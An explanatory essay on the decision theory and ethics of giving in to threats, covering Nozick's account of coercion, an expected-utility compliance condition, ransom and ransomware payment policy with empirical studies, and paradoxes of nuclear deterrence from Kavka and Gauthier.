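# Threats and infinite stakes as reasons to obey a powerful agent

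## How a threat becomes a reason to comply

A threat is a declared intention to make someone worse off than they would otherwise be unless they do what the speaker demands. Lawyers and political philosophers have written about threats for centuries. Game theorists and decision theorists took up the subject in the twentieth century, and they mostly ask how a rational person should respond to a threat. One question is whether it is irrational to disobey an agent who can punish or reward you enough. This question arises with a kidnapper who wants a ransom and with a state that has nuclear weapons. Philosophers have also asked it about agents of unlimited power, such as a god who can grant eternal happiness or inflict eternal torment.

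The size of a threatened punishment is only one of four quantities that bear on whether to comply. Someone who considers only the size can easily get the answer wrong, even when the punishment would be far worse than meeting the demand.

### Threats, offers and warnings

Much of the modern discussion starts from "Coercion", a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In both a threat and an offer, one person undertakes to bring about some consequence if and only if another person acts in a certain way. Nozick told them apart by a baseline, which is what would have happened had the speaker made no demand. A threat, unlike an offer, leaves the person who refuses worse off than this baseline.

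The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* illustrates the test with a robber and a salesman. The robber will hurt a passer-by if she keeps her valuables and leave her alone if she hands them over. The test compares the outcome she likes less with the baseline. People who keep their valuables do not normally get hurt, so the robber's proposal is a threat. The salesman will provide a holiday if the customer pays and no holiday if she does not. Going without a free holiday is normal, so his proposal is an offer. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber, but the same words could be an offer from a drug company with a life-saving medicine, so the wording does not determine which it is. Some proposals combine a reward for obedience with a punishment for refusal, and by this test they count as threats.

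Warnings also describe bad consequences, but the speaker has not chosen those consequences to make refusal unattractive. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on Nozick's essay, describes an employer who announces that the business will close if the workers vote for a union. The announcement is a threat if the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing only to deter the vote. It is a warning if the employer would prefer to close after such a vote and is merely informing the workers. The announcement is harder to classify if the employer would close anyway but makes it to sway the vote. In a similar case, a teacher tells a lazy student that he is going to fail. Nozick was inclined to see no threat here, because the teacher would fail the student whether or not the news made him work.

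The baseline is open to dispute, as Nozick showed with an example. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs some task. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two baselines. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens (the statistical baseline), since refusal leaves the slave no worse off than on any other morning. It is a threat compared with what ought to happen (the moral baseline), since nobody should be beating the slave at all.

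Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which for the slave is the moral one. Michael Gorr replied that if preferences matter when the two baselines differ, they should also matter when the baselines agree. But customers would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a company that cuts off people who do not pay would be making coercive threats, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. David Zimmerman kept a morally neutral baseline and argued that offers are also coercive when the person making them is actively keeping the recipient out of a better situation.

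### The compliance condition

Whether to give in is a separate question from what to call the proposal. Expected utility is the standard tool for deciding whether to give in. Utility measures how good or bad an outcome is for someone, and an act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. On the standard theory, a rational person picks the act with the highest expected utility.

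Let H be the size of the threatened harm and c the cost of complying. Let p be the chance of the harm if the victim refuses, and q its chance if the victim complies. Count a situation with neither the cost nor the harm as zero. Refusing then has an expected utility of −p × H. Complying has an expected utility of −c − q × H, because the victim pays the cost for certain and still bears whatever risk remains. Complying is better when

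−c − q × H > −p × H

Adding p × H and c to both sides gives the compliance condition:

**(p − q) × H > c**

Obedience lowers the chance of the harm by p − q, so the protection that the victim gets for c is worth (p − q)H.

Suppose the demand is for $10,000, the harm is equivalent to losing $100,000, and the chance of suffering it after a refusal is 0.3. (Dollars stand in for utility here, which assumes that each dollar matters as much as the next.) Refusing has an expected cost of $30,000. If q, the chance of harm after compliance, is 0.05, complying has an expected cost of $10,000 + $5,000 = $15,000, and the victim should pay. If q is 0.25, complying has an expected cost of $10,000 + $25,000 = $35,000, and the victim should refuse. The two cases differ only in how much paying reduces the chance of harm, and paying is the better choice only when q is below 0.2.

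The table gives the value of (p − q) × H for larger harms, with p still at 0.3. The victim should comply wherever this value exceeds $10,000.

| Size of harm (H) | q = 0.05 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.30 | q = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $0 | −$5,000 |
| $1 million | $250,000 | $50,000 | $0 | −$50,000 |
| $1 billion | $250 million | $50 million | $0 | −$50 million |

At q = 0.25 the victim should refuse when the harm is $100,000 and comply when it is $1 million, so a bigger punishment can indeed turn a reasonable refusal into a mistake. Dividing the condition by H shows how far this goes. The victim should comply when p − q exceeds c/H, and as H grows without limit, c/H shrinks towards zero. The cost of the demand drops out, and everything depends on whether p exceeds q. When the two are equal, no finite harm is large enough to justify paying. When obedience makes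 the harm more likely, a larger H is a stronger reason to refuse. Enormous stakes therefore put all the weight on the sign of p − q, which may be very hard to estimate when the gap is tiny. (A literally infinite H causes further trouble, which Pascal's wager brings out.)

Some philosophers deny that H can grow without limit. If utility is bounded, no outcome is better than a fixed ceiling or worse than a fixed floor, and the largest possible harm is the distance between them. If complying means giving up a millionth of that distance in utility, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the harm by more than one in a million, whatever the agent threatens.

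The condition also covers promises, because missing a reward can count as the harm. Suppose someone promises $50,000 for work that costs you $10,000 to do, and you think there is a 60% chance of payment if you do it and none if you don't. Complying lowers the chance of missing the reward from 1 to 0.4. That reduction of 0.6, multiplied by $50,000, is $30,000, which is more than the $10,000 cost, so you should do the work.

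This arithmetic leaves out the baseline. Stuart Armstrong's *Duller blackmail definitions* (2013) compares an offer to sell you something with an offer to sell you back what the seller has stolen from you. In his view, paying and not paying can lead to the same futures in both cases, and only the baseline, the starting point for comparison, differs. He still wanted a definition of blackmail, because he was looking for a theory of rational choice whose followers would resist blackmail but be able to negotiate. The baseline matters when the way a person responds affects which proposals other people make.

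### Credibility, assurance and policy

The value of p depends largely on credibility. A threat is credible if the victim has reason to believe the threatener will carry it out after a refusal, and many threats are not. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, models blackmail as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the result or punish. Punishing usually has some downside for the threatener, and it may gain him nothing once the victim has resisted, so the threat is inherently implausible. Ellsberg lists four ways to overcome this problem. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he doesn't punish, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear or actually be irrational. Binding oneself is the clearest example of a commitment, which is an arrangement or disposition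 that makes an agent act in a stated way later, even if acting otherwise would then be better for it.

The value of q depends on assurance, the victim's grounds for believing that compliance will prevent the harm. The victim usually has to comply first and hope that the threatener keeps their word. Thomas Hobbes described the same problem with contracts in the seventeenth century: "he that performs first has no assurance the other will perform after". His remedy was a state strong enough to punish whoever breaks the agreement. No state will enforce the bargain for someone who pays a criminal, or for the subject of a ruler whom no court can reach.

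Power alone does not create a gap between p and q. A violent man who enjoys hurting people may be very likely to hurt you if you refuse and almost as likely to hurt you if you obey. A milder man is better placed to get your compliance if he reliably punishes refusal and leaves you alone when you obey.

So far the victim has faced a single demand. A policy is a rule for responding to every case of a kind, and it should be judged by its overall results. Policies matter with threats because threateners choose their targets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, in discussing how far to excuse people who give in, that a would-be coercer has less reason to try when they know someone will not yield. Refusing may therefore be the better policy, even where giving in would be the better act, if it prevents enough demands. The kidnapper's ransom example gives a break-even rule for how many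 are enough. Refusing every offer lacks this advantage, because someone known for doing so loses trades that would have left them better off. Nor can a policy of refusal deter anything in the case of a genuine warning, since the consequence would follow anyway.

### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

The probabilities p and q can mean two different things, and decision theorists disagree about which meaning should guide a choice. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which William Newcomb devised and Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A player can see $1,000 inside box A but cannot see into box B, which is opaque. The player may take both boxes or just B. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in box B if it predicted that the player would take only B, and has left the box empty if it predicted that the player would take both.

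Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 if you take only B, but only $11,000 if you take both (a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000). EDT therefore recommends taking only B.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Nothing the player does now can change what is in box B. If box B holds the million, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 rather than the $1 million from taking only box B. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 rather than nothing. Taking both yields $1,000 more in either case, so the causal decision theorist takes both. Nozick reported that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split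 almost evenly on which answer is right. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

With most threats the two theories agree, because the threatener waits to see what the victim does. They come apart when punishment follows a prediction. Imagine a ruler who last night signed irrevocable orders to punish everyone he expected to disobey today, and who is right 99% of the time. Using the earlier figures of $10,000 for the cost and $100,000 for the harm, the evidential decision theorist sets p at 0.99 and q at 0.01 and obeys. The causal decision theorist reasons that the order either exists or does not, so that obeying today cannot lower the risk. For her p equals q, and she refuses. (A third view, functional decision theory, becomes important with a blackmailer who can predict the victim.)

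### Prudence, morality and authority

A victim who meets the compliance condition has a prudential reason to obey, meaning a reason based on the victim's own welfare. This doesn't show that obeying is morally right or that the powerful agent has the authority to command. Each of those claims needs its own argument. Handing your wallet to an armed robber may be prudent, and hardly anyone would call it wrong, but the robber has no right to it.

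Prudence and morality differ most clearly when the demand is to harm someone else. Alan Wertheimer's account of coercion, as Kiener describes it, includes a test of whether the victim is morally entitled to give in. A person may be entitled to damage a car to avoid losing an arm, but nobody is entitled to kill to save a flower bed. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to the idea that a terrible enough threat justifies anything is that people have also done harm under the extreme inducements of fame, wealth or love, and few would excuse them because the temptation was strong. A utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally, can apply the compliance condition to moral questions by letting H and c cover the gains and losses of everyone affected, but the result is a moral verdict only for those who accept utilitarianism.

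The classic writers disagree about authority. Hobbes held that "covenants extorted by fear are valid", so a promise made under threat can create a real obligation, at least where the promise is needed to save one's life and no sovereign forbids it. John Locke thought that force beyond what the law allows carries no authority. He gave the example of an officer who has the legal power to arrest a man in the street. If the officer breaks into the man's house to serve the same writ, the man may resist him as he would a thief. The officer is just as strong indoors as he was in the street, so his right to make the arrest cannot have come from his strength.

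## A kidnapper demands a ransom

In an ordinary kidnapping, the stakes are large but finite, and the compliance condition is easy to apply. Suppose a kidnapper seizes a company's employee and demands $1 million, and the company considers the employee's death as bad as losing $20 million. Paying may be sensible if the company considers only this kidnapper, but other kidnappers may learn that it paid and target its other employees.

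### A single demand

The table applies the blackmail game from Ellsberg's 1959 lecture to the kidnapping. The payoffs are invented and in millions of dollars, with the company's first and the kidnapper's second. Killing the hostage lowers the kidnapper's payoff by the equivalent of $2 million, because the police would hunt him harder and a court would give him a longer sentence.

| | Kidnapper releases the hostage | Kidnapper kills the hostage |
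|---|---|---|
| Company pays | −1, 1 | −21, −1 |
| Company refuses | 0, 0 | −20, −2 |

Whatever the company does, the kidnapper is $2 million better off if he releases the hostage. A company that was sure he would follow his own interests could refuse to pay and still get its employee back. Ellsberg found most threats implausible for this reason.

The company is unlikely to be that sure the kidnapper is bluffing, and a small doubt is enough to make paying worthwhile. If the kidnapper always releases hostages after payment, q is zero and the compliance condition becomes pH > c, or p > c/H. Here c/H is 1/20, so the company should pay if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the kidnapper will kill after a refusal.

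Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this kind of threshold the "critical risk". He was writing about nuclear war, where the Soviet Union's critical risk was the chance of an American attack at which it would be indifferent between striking first and waiting. For the victim of a ransom demand, the critical risk is the chance of punishment above which giving in is the better choice. It equals c/H when payment guarantees safety and q + c/H when a chance q of punishment remains after payment. If kidnappers kill one hostage in ten even after payment, the company's critical risk rises from 5% to 15%.

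A low critical risk helps explain why flimsy threats succeed. InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), a column by Tim Harford about Ellsberg's lecture, describes an old lady who walked into a bank in December 1958 and put a glass of colourless liquid on the counter. Her note said that it was acid and that she would throw it unless the teller filled a bag with money. Throwing it would have gained her nothing and lengthened her prison sentence, so a quick-thinking teller might have refused. But the money belonged to the bank, so c was close to zero for the teller, as was his critical risk, and he handed the money over. When police arrested the woman at a later robbery, the glass held tap water. Banks responded by installing locks and alarms that staff could not override, so the decision no longer rested with the people who had the least reason to refuse.

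The kidnapper can therefore raise the victim's estimate of p, for instance by seeming unstable, or lower the critical risk by asking for less. A demand for $10 million would give the company a critical risk of 50%, compared with 5% for a demand for $1 million. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art outside the scope of logic, because everything depends on subjective estimates of payoffs and risks.

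The size of the ransom depends on bargaining. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as two people haggling over the gains from a trade, since both sides would rather settle than see the threat carried out. If the company puts p at 0.5, it would rather pay anything up to $10 million than refuse, and the kidnapper would rather take any sum than get nothing. But unlike a buyer or seller, the company would have been better off if the other party had never come along, so it has a reason to care about what the next kidnapper expects.

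### How much deterrence a refuser needs

A company that expects many demands should compare policies. Suppose that over ten years it would face a certain number of demands if it had a reputation for paying, and a smaller number if it had a reputation for refusing. Call these numbers N(pay) and N(refuse). Assume again that payment guarantees safety. Each demand then costs a payer c, and it costs a refuser pH on average. Refusing is the better policy when

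N(refuse) × pH < N(pay) × c

Dividing both sides by N(pay) × pH gives a break-even rule:

**N(refuse) / N(pay) < c / (pH)**

With c at $1 million, H at $20 million and p at 0.5, the right-hand side is 1/10. A known payer facing 20 demands would spend $20 million on ransoms, and a known refuser would lose as much, on average, from only two demands. Refusal must therefore cut the number of demands by more than 90% to beat paying. The 1/10 is also the critical risk divided by the actual risk (5% divided by 50%), so the further the actual risk exceeds the critical risk, the larger the share of future demands that refusal has to prevent.

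When payment does not guarantee safety, a payer's expected loss per demand is c + qH, and the right-hand side becomes (c + qH)/(pH). The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even ratio | Cut in demands needed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.10 | more than 90% |
| The death counts as a loss of $200 million | 0.01 | more than 99% |
| Kidnappers carry out only one threat in five | 0.25 | more than 75% |
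| Kidnappers kill one hostage in ten after payment | 0.30 | more than 70% |
| Kidnappers charge known payers $4 million | 0.40 | more than 60% |

A policy of refusing to pay is harder to justify when the threatened harm, H, is larger. If H is enormous, the policy has to deter almost every demand, because the harm from one refused demand outweighs the savings from deterring a great many others. Refusal is easier to justify when payment is less likely to free the hostage, since people who pay lose hostages too.

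Rising ransoms are another reason to refuse to pay. A kidnapper who knows that his victim will pay has little reason to keep his demand low. In Argentina in the 1970s, companies routinely paid to recover their executives from urban guerrillas. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a RAND Corporation paper, reports that ransom demands there climbed from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

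The rule also assumes that one party suffers all the harm from refusing and gets all the benefits. This is roughly true of a government or a large company. It is false for most families, who will probably never face a second ransom demand. A family's refusal may protect strangers, but the family has little self-interested reason to refuse, and the calculation for a single demand is the one that matters to it.

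### The chain-store paradox

Even a company with a long future benefits from refusing only if kidnappers come to expect it. In 1978 the German economist Reinhard Selten published an argument that seemed to rule this out. In his example, the chain-store paradox, a chain has shops in 20 towns. In each town, one after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or fight a ruinous price war. Everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns.

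| What happens in a town | Rival's payoff | Chain store's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 1 | 5 |
| The rival enters and the chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| The rival enters and the chain fights | 0 | 0 |

A price war costs the chain 2, and scaring off one later rival gains it 3, so a war is worthwhile if it scares off even one. But in the twentieth town no rivals remain to be scared off, so if the twentieth rival enters, the chain does better to share the market. That rival knows this and will enter whatever happened before. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore cannot influence the twentieth rival, so the chain has no reason to fight there either, and the nineteenth rival enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All 20 rivals enter, and the chain earns 40 in total by sharing every market, when it might have earned close to 100.

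Game theorists call this method backward induction. Selten accepted that the argument was valid but said that in the chain's position he would still fight the early rivals. Most people share his intuition, which is why he called the result a paradox.

The company facing kidnappers is in the same position as the chain, with refusing in place of fighting. If everyone knows that exactly 20 kidnappers will have an opportunity, and that the company would rather pay than refuse in any single case, it will pay the last one. Nothing it does with the nineteenth can change that, so it pays him as well, and so on back to the first. Announcing a policy of refusal makes no difference, because every kidnapper can work out that the company will abandon it. (The argument needs a known last kidnapper. Without one the induction has nowhere to start.)

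### How slight doubt restores a reputation

Two papers from 1982 showed how fragile this result is. In one, "Reputation and Imperfect Information", David Kreps and Robert Wilson made the rivals slightly unsure what kind of opponent they faced. The chain is most likely an ordinary business that would rather share the market, but there is a small chance that it prefers to fight every time.

The ordinary chain can now exploit the doubt by imitating the fighter. Each time it fights, later rivals think it more likely that it really is a fighter. The first time it shares a market, the remaining rivals learn that it is ordinary, because a true fighter would never share, and they all enter. An ordinary chain with many towns ahead of it therefore has good reason to fight. The early rivals understand this and stay out, even though they still think the chain is probably ordinary. The ordinary chain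 starts to give way only towards the end, when it has few markets left to protect.

Very little doubt about the chain is enough to keep most rivals out. With Selten's payoffs, a rival gains 1 if the chain shares the market and loses 1 if it fights, so he stays out when he thinks a fight is more likely than not. Kreps and Wilson's solution implies that he stays out if the chance that the chain is a true fighter exceeds (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of towns left to play, including his own. If that chance is 1%, rivals stay out while seven or more towns remain, because (1/2)⁷ is about 0.8%. That keeps out the first 14 of 20 rivals, or the first 94 of 100. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts reached a similar conclusion the same year in "Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence", which explained why a firm might rationally sell at a loss to drive out one competitor and discourage others.

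A company can gain a reputation for refusing to pay in the same way. Kidnappers need only suspect that its directors might never pay, out of principle or stubbornness. Directors who would privately prefer to pay then have a reason to act as if they never would.

But the company's payoffs are much worse than the chain's. Refusing costs it $9 million more than paying, on average, and each kidnapper it deters saves it $1 million. Pretending to be a refuser can therefore be worthwhile only if it deters more than nine later kidnappers, whereas the chain recovers the cost of a price war by deterring one rival. Preventing nine demands for each one refused is the same 90% cut as before. The company also has to refuse every time, because a single payment that becomes public reveals that it was pretending.

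Killing a hostage after a refusal earns the kidnapper nothing, but one who plans further kidnappings may want later victims to believe his threats. Jenkins notes that kidnappers with several captives sometimes kill a few to press the remaining families and employers to pay quickly. Kidnappers also have reason to release hostages after payment, since nobody would pay a gang known for killing them anyway. The more kidnappings both sides expect, the more reason victims have to refuse and kidnappers have to punish refusal. Each side would like to make a binding commitment before the other does, and this contest is far more dangerous between nuclear powers.

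### Whether refusing prevents kidnappings

The United States has been the country best known for refusing such demands. In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon said at a press conference that the government would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the group killed both Americans and a Belgian official. American policy ever since has been to refuse concessions to terrorists.

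Jenkins, who began studying the question for RAND in the 1970s, doubts that this policy has deterred anyone. He suggests that kidnappers might not know about the policy, might not believe it, or might not care. Of the 356 kidnappings of Americans recorded between 1970 and 2016, at least 18 were carried out by remote tribal groups or lone individuals who are unlikely to have understood it. The perpetrators of another 118 are unknown, but they seem mostly to have been criminal gangs after money. A gang has no reason to care whether the money comes from the American government or the hostage's employer, and the government does not stop private parties from paying.

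The Reagan administration gave kidnappers reason to doubt its refusal to make concessions when it secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to get hostages out of Lebanon. In Kreps and Wilson's terms, such a lapse reveals that a government was only pretending to be firm. The sales also failed to free all the hostages, because the captors took new ones while they were releasing others.

Many terrorists also want things they can get even if their demands are refused. They may take hostages for publicity, as shields against bombing, or to kill on camera. In the reputation models, a kidnapper whose demand is refused ends up worse off than if he had kidnapped no one. If he gains from the kidnapping itself, even a perfect reputation for refusing may not deter him.

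*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the strongest evidence for refusal. It compares three groups: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten countries with a reputation for paying, such as France, Germany and Italy. Its statistical model estimates how the rate of kidnappings responded to kidnappers' earlier successes in winning concessions, while allowing the rate to jump at certain dates. Such successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period 1978–2013.

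These effects are large, but smaller than the break-even rule requires. If paying leads to 87% more kidnappings, a refuser faces 1/1.87, or about 53%, as many as a payer. That is a cut of 47%, and the example required more than 90%. The comparison is rough, because no group in the study always paid or always refused. Jenkins reports that between 2001 and 2013 kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans and 23.8% of those involving citizens of the ten paying countries. The gap between a perfect refuser and a reliable payer could therefore be wider than any gap Brandt and colleagues observed.

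Other researchers found no such effect. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* summarises the Washington think tank's 2017 study of 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016. Citizens of countries that made concessions did not appear to be kidnapped at disproportionately high rates. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of the US Military Academy at West Point similarly concluded in 2015 that jihadist groups mostly seize whichever foreigners are within reach.

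The studies disagree partly because their methods differ. Brandt and colleagues looked at how kidnappings in each group of countries changed after concessions, while New America compared nationalities. Comparing nationalities is risky because nobody knows how many citizens of each country were living within reach of kidnappers. Americans are the most common victims, but a great many Americans are abroad. Changes over time can also have causes other than concessions. Jenkins suggests that kidnappings of Europeans may have risen because al-Qaeda's kidnappers were operating in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find.

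The studies agree more on what happens to the hostages. New America found that jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in three Britons and one in four Americans. Loertscher and Milton found that such groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western ones.

The example is more realistic with those two rates as p and q. If c is $1 million and H is $20 million, the break-even ratio is (1 + 2.4)/9.4, or about 0.36, so refusal must cut kidnappings by about 64%. The most favourable estimate from Brandt and colleagues is a cut of 47%, which is too small. A 47% cut would be enough if each payment cost more than about $2.6 million, including the damage that terrorists do with the money.

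That damage is hard to measure. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47 rifles it would buy. But New America estimated that ransoms made up no more than 4% of the income of the Islamic State group (ISIS) in 2014. Jihadists also hate the United States for reasons unrelated to ransoms, so they might have killed many of the Americans even after payment. In that case q is closer to p than these figures suggest, and refusing gives up less.

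Newer research on what ransom money funds is also mixed. Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* describes a study of attacks by two jihadist groups in West Africa between 2017 and 2023. The study compared how attacks changed with and without a ransom payment, and found that payments were followed by more or deadlier attacks in some cases but not in others. A review of ransom practice in 20 countries, which includes three case studies, found no consistent relation between ransoms and attacks, according to the abstract reproduced by Insight Threat Intelligence. Neither work measured later kidnappings, so they bear more on the harm a payment may do than on whether refusing to pay deters kidnappers.

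Jenkins thinks that catching kidnappers matters more than refusing to pay them. Brazil released prisoners in exchange for diplomats kidnapped in 1969 and 1970, and the number rose from 15 for the American ambassador to 70 for the Swiss one. Uruguay refused to bargain, but kidnappings continued there too. They had declined in both countries by the mid-1970s, after the authorities crushed the groups responsible, often brutally. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms, and kidnappers can expect arrest and a long sentence. Kidnapping for ransom has remained uncommon there. The threat of prison deters a kidnapper whether or not he expects the ransom to be paid.

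### Banning ransomware payments

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals an organisation's data so that criminals can demand money for its return. Victims who would rather pay can undermine a policy of refusal. On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would forbid public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to pay. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* lists hospitals, schools, councils, power stations and transport hubs among those covered. Medium and large businesses would have to report attacks but could still pay.

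The ban is not yet law. Ministers consulted on it in January 2025 and confirmed that July that they would go ahead. They now intend to put it in the National Security Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that they have not given a timetable or explained how they will enforce the ban. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites a BBC report that organisations which pay could face fines, and that the ban will also cover payments to criminals who steal data and threaten to publish it.

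A legal ban does two things that a private reputation cannot easily do. It applies to every covered body at once, including those that have never faced a demand, so attackers do not have to learn about each one. It also makes paying the ransom more expensive for the victim by adding a fine. A hospital with the same figures as the company above would gain $9 million on average by paying, so to deter it, the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught would have to exceed $9 million. Hospital managers who expect patients to die may put H far above $20 million, and then hardly any fine would be large enough. The ban would have to rely on their respect for the law or on making payment practically impossible.

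People disagree about whether the ban will deter attackers. Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 72% of consultation respondents supported the ban and 60% believed it would deter attacks on the bodies it covers. Some participants at an early 2025 workshop held by RUSI, a London defence think tank, were more doubtful. According to Help Net Security, they argued that most ransomware gangs are opportunists who do not single out Britain, and that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total. A gang that attacks whatever it can break into may not notice that one group of victims has stopped paying, and N(refuse) would then stay close to N(pay).

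Attackers who do notice may switch to other targets. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won't stop ransomware. Resilience might*, an opinion piece published before the December announcement, predicted that a partial ban would push them towards private firms and suppliers with weaker defences. In Argentina, guerrillas similarly turned from government officials to company executives after the government refused to bargain. A hospital benefits as much from an attack moving elsewhere as from it never happening, but a government that cares about all its citizens has to subtract the harm to the new victims from the ban's benefits. A wider ban could avoid this problem, but according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*, ministers consider a ban on all private companies disproportionate. Italy and Colombia each outlawed ransom payments to kidnappers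 for a time, and Jenkins saw little effect in either country.

Even a ban that eventually works won't deter attackers at first. James Neilson, an executive at the security firm OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that the law risks "either criminalizing victims, who are often desperate when they pay", or leaving those who obey it with long and costly disruption. On the figures used here, each early victim loses $9 million more than it would by paying, so ten lose an extra $90 million. The benefit goes to other bodies that attackers later leave alone.

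One reply is that public bodies belong to the same state, which can spread the loss by compensating those that suffer for refusing to pay. This would not weaken deterrence, since the attackers would still get nothing. The Cabinet Office announced £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses, but no compensation for hospitals or councils. Compensation would also come too late for a patient whose treatment was delayed while the computers were down.

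Better defences would help both early and late victims. Jen Ellis, a security consultant quoted by Eastern Eye, doubts that the ban will stop attacks but thinks it could encourage organisations to prepare for them. Preparation lowers H, so refusing has to prevent fewer demands to be worthwhile. If good backups reduced the hospital's loss from $20 million to $4 million, refusing would have to prevent just over half of the demands instead of nine-tenths. If they reduced it below $2 million, the hospital would do better to refuse even a single demand, with or without a ban.

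## Nuclear deterrence and the race to commit first

A kidnapper who kills a hostage after a refusal can hope that later victims will take him more seriously, but a government that has lost its cities to a surprise nuclear attack may have nothing left to protect by retaliating. Retaliation would also kill millions of people who had no part in the attack. An attacker who foresees this might not fear the threat of retaliation, yet nuclear-armed states have relied on that threat since the early Cold War.

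### Intending what it would be wrong to do

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka described a nation, N, whose only reliable way to prevent an attack by its one nuclear rival is to threaten retaliation. N is confident that the threat will work, but only if N means it, because the rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies. N also knows that if the rival attacked anyway, N would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, including the risk that the fallout would destroy the human race.

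Kavka argued that N should intend to retaliate even though retaliating would be wrong. Philosophers had generally assumed that it is wrong to intend what you know to be wrong. This is plausible when the main effect of an intention is the act that follows from it. But N's intention can also deter its rival, and if it does, N never has occasion to retaliate.

He then argued that a rational and morally good government could not form this intention. Its leaders could vow to retaliate, but a rational intention has to rest on reasons for the act, and they know that the reasons against retaliating are conclusive. A vengeful government could form the intention. The good leaders may therefore have a duty to corrupt themselves, for instance through re-education that makes them care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka credits Donald Regan with a shorter argument for the same conclusion,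 in which a villain credibly threatens to kill a great many hostages unless a good man corrupts himself.

These paradoxes are about morality, but Kavka saw that self-interest raises the same problem, because an agent can benefit from being disposed to do something that would harm it. For example, a small country may deter a larger one if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal.

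As an invented example, suppose N counts a nuclear attack as a loss of 100 and retaliation as a further loss of 10. The chance of an attack is 20% if the rival expects no retaliation and 2% if it expects retaliation. N's expected loss is 20 without the intention to retaliate and 2% of 110, or 2.2, with it, so N should clearly form the intention if it can. But once an attack has happened, retaliating only raises N's loss from 100 to 110.

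The philosopher David Lewis stressed in *Devil's Bargains* (1984) that not every case of deterrence is paradoxical. Forming the intention may be a mistake because it is too risky or unlikely to succeed. On the figures above, N gains from the intention only if it cuts the chance of an attack from 20% to below about 18%. If it cuts the chance only to 19%, the expected loss is 20.9, and N would do better to make no threat.

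### Gauthier's defence of retaliation

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that carrying out the threat could be rational after all. According to MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, Gauthier reasoned that it is rational to form an intention if forming it has the highest expected utility, and that it is rational to act on an intention if it was rational to form it. On this view, N should fire its missiles after the attack, because firing them is part of the plan that was best when N adopted it.

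The game theorists Brams and Kilgour objected that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a precommitment guarantees retaliation. A machine that fires automatically would provide that guarantee, since nobody would have to decide whether firing is rational. But if N's leaders still have a choice, the fact that the threat once looked like a good bet doesn't obviously give them a reason to turn a loss of 100 into a loss of 110.

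Gauthier later had doubts of his own. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he still held that people should judge a way of making decisions by how well their lives go when they use it, including the opportunities it opens up. But he now separated threats from assurances, which are sincere statements that you will do something for someone else.

Gauthier's example of an assurance involves two farmers who would each gain from the other's help with the harvest. The first farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week later. The first farmer is about to sell up and move to Florida, so he will have nothing to gain by returning his neighbour's help. If both farmers know he will reason this way, his neighbour won't help him, and each will harvest alone. He does better if he can sincerely promise to return the help, but he can do that only if he thinks it will be rational to keep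 his word. Gauthier concluded that it is rational, because promising and then helping leaves the farmer better off than making no promise.

Gauthier applied the same reasoning to a puzzle of Kavka's. A wealthy scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning that will make you ill for a day. By morning the money is either in your account or not, so drinking the toxin will only make you ill. Kavka thought it could not be rational to drink it. Gauthier thought it could, since someone who forms the intention and drinks the toxin ends up a million dollars richer for one day's illness.

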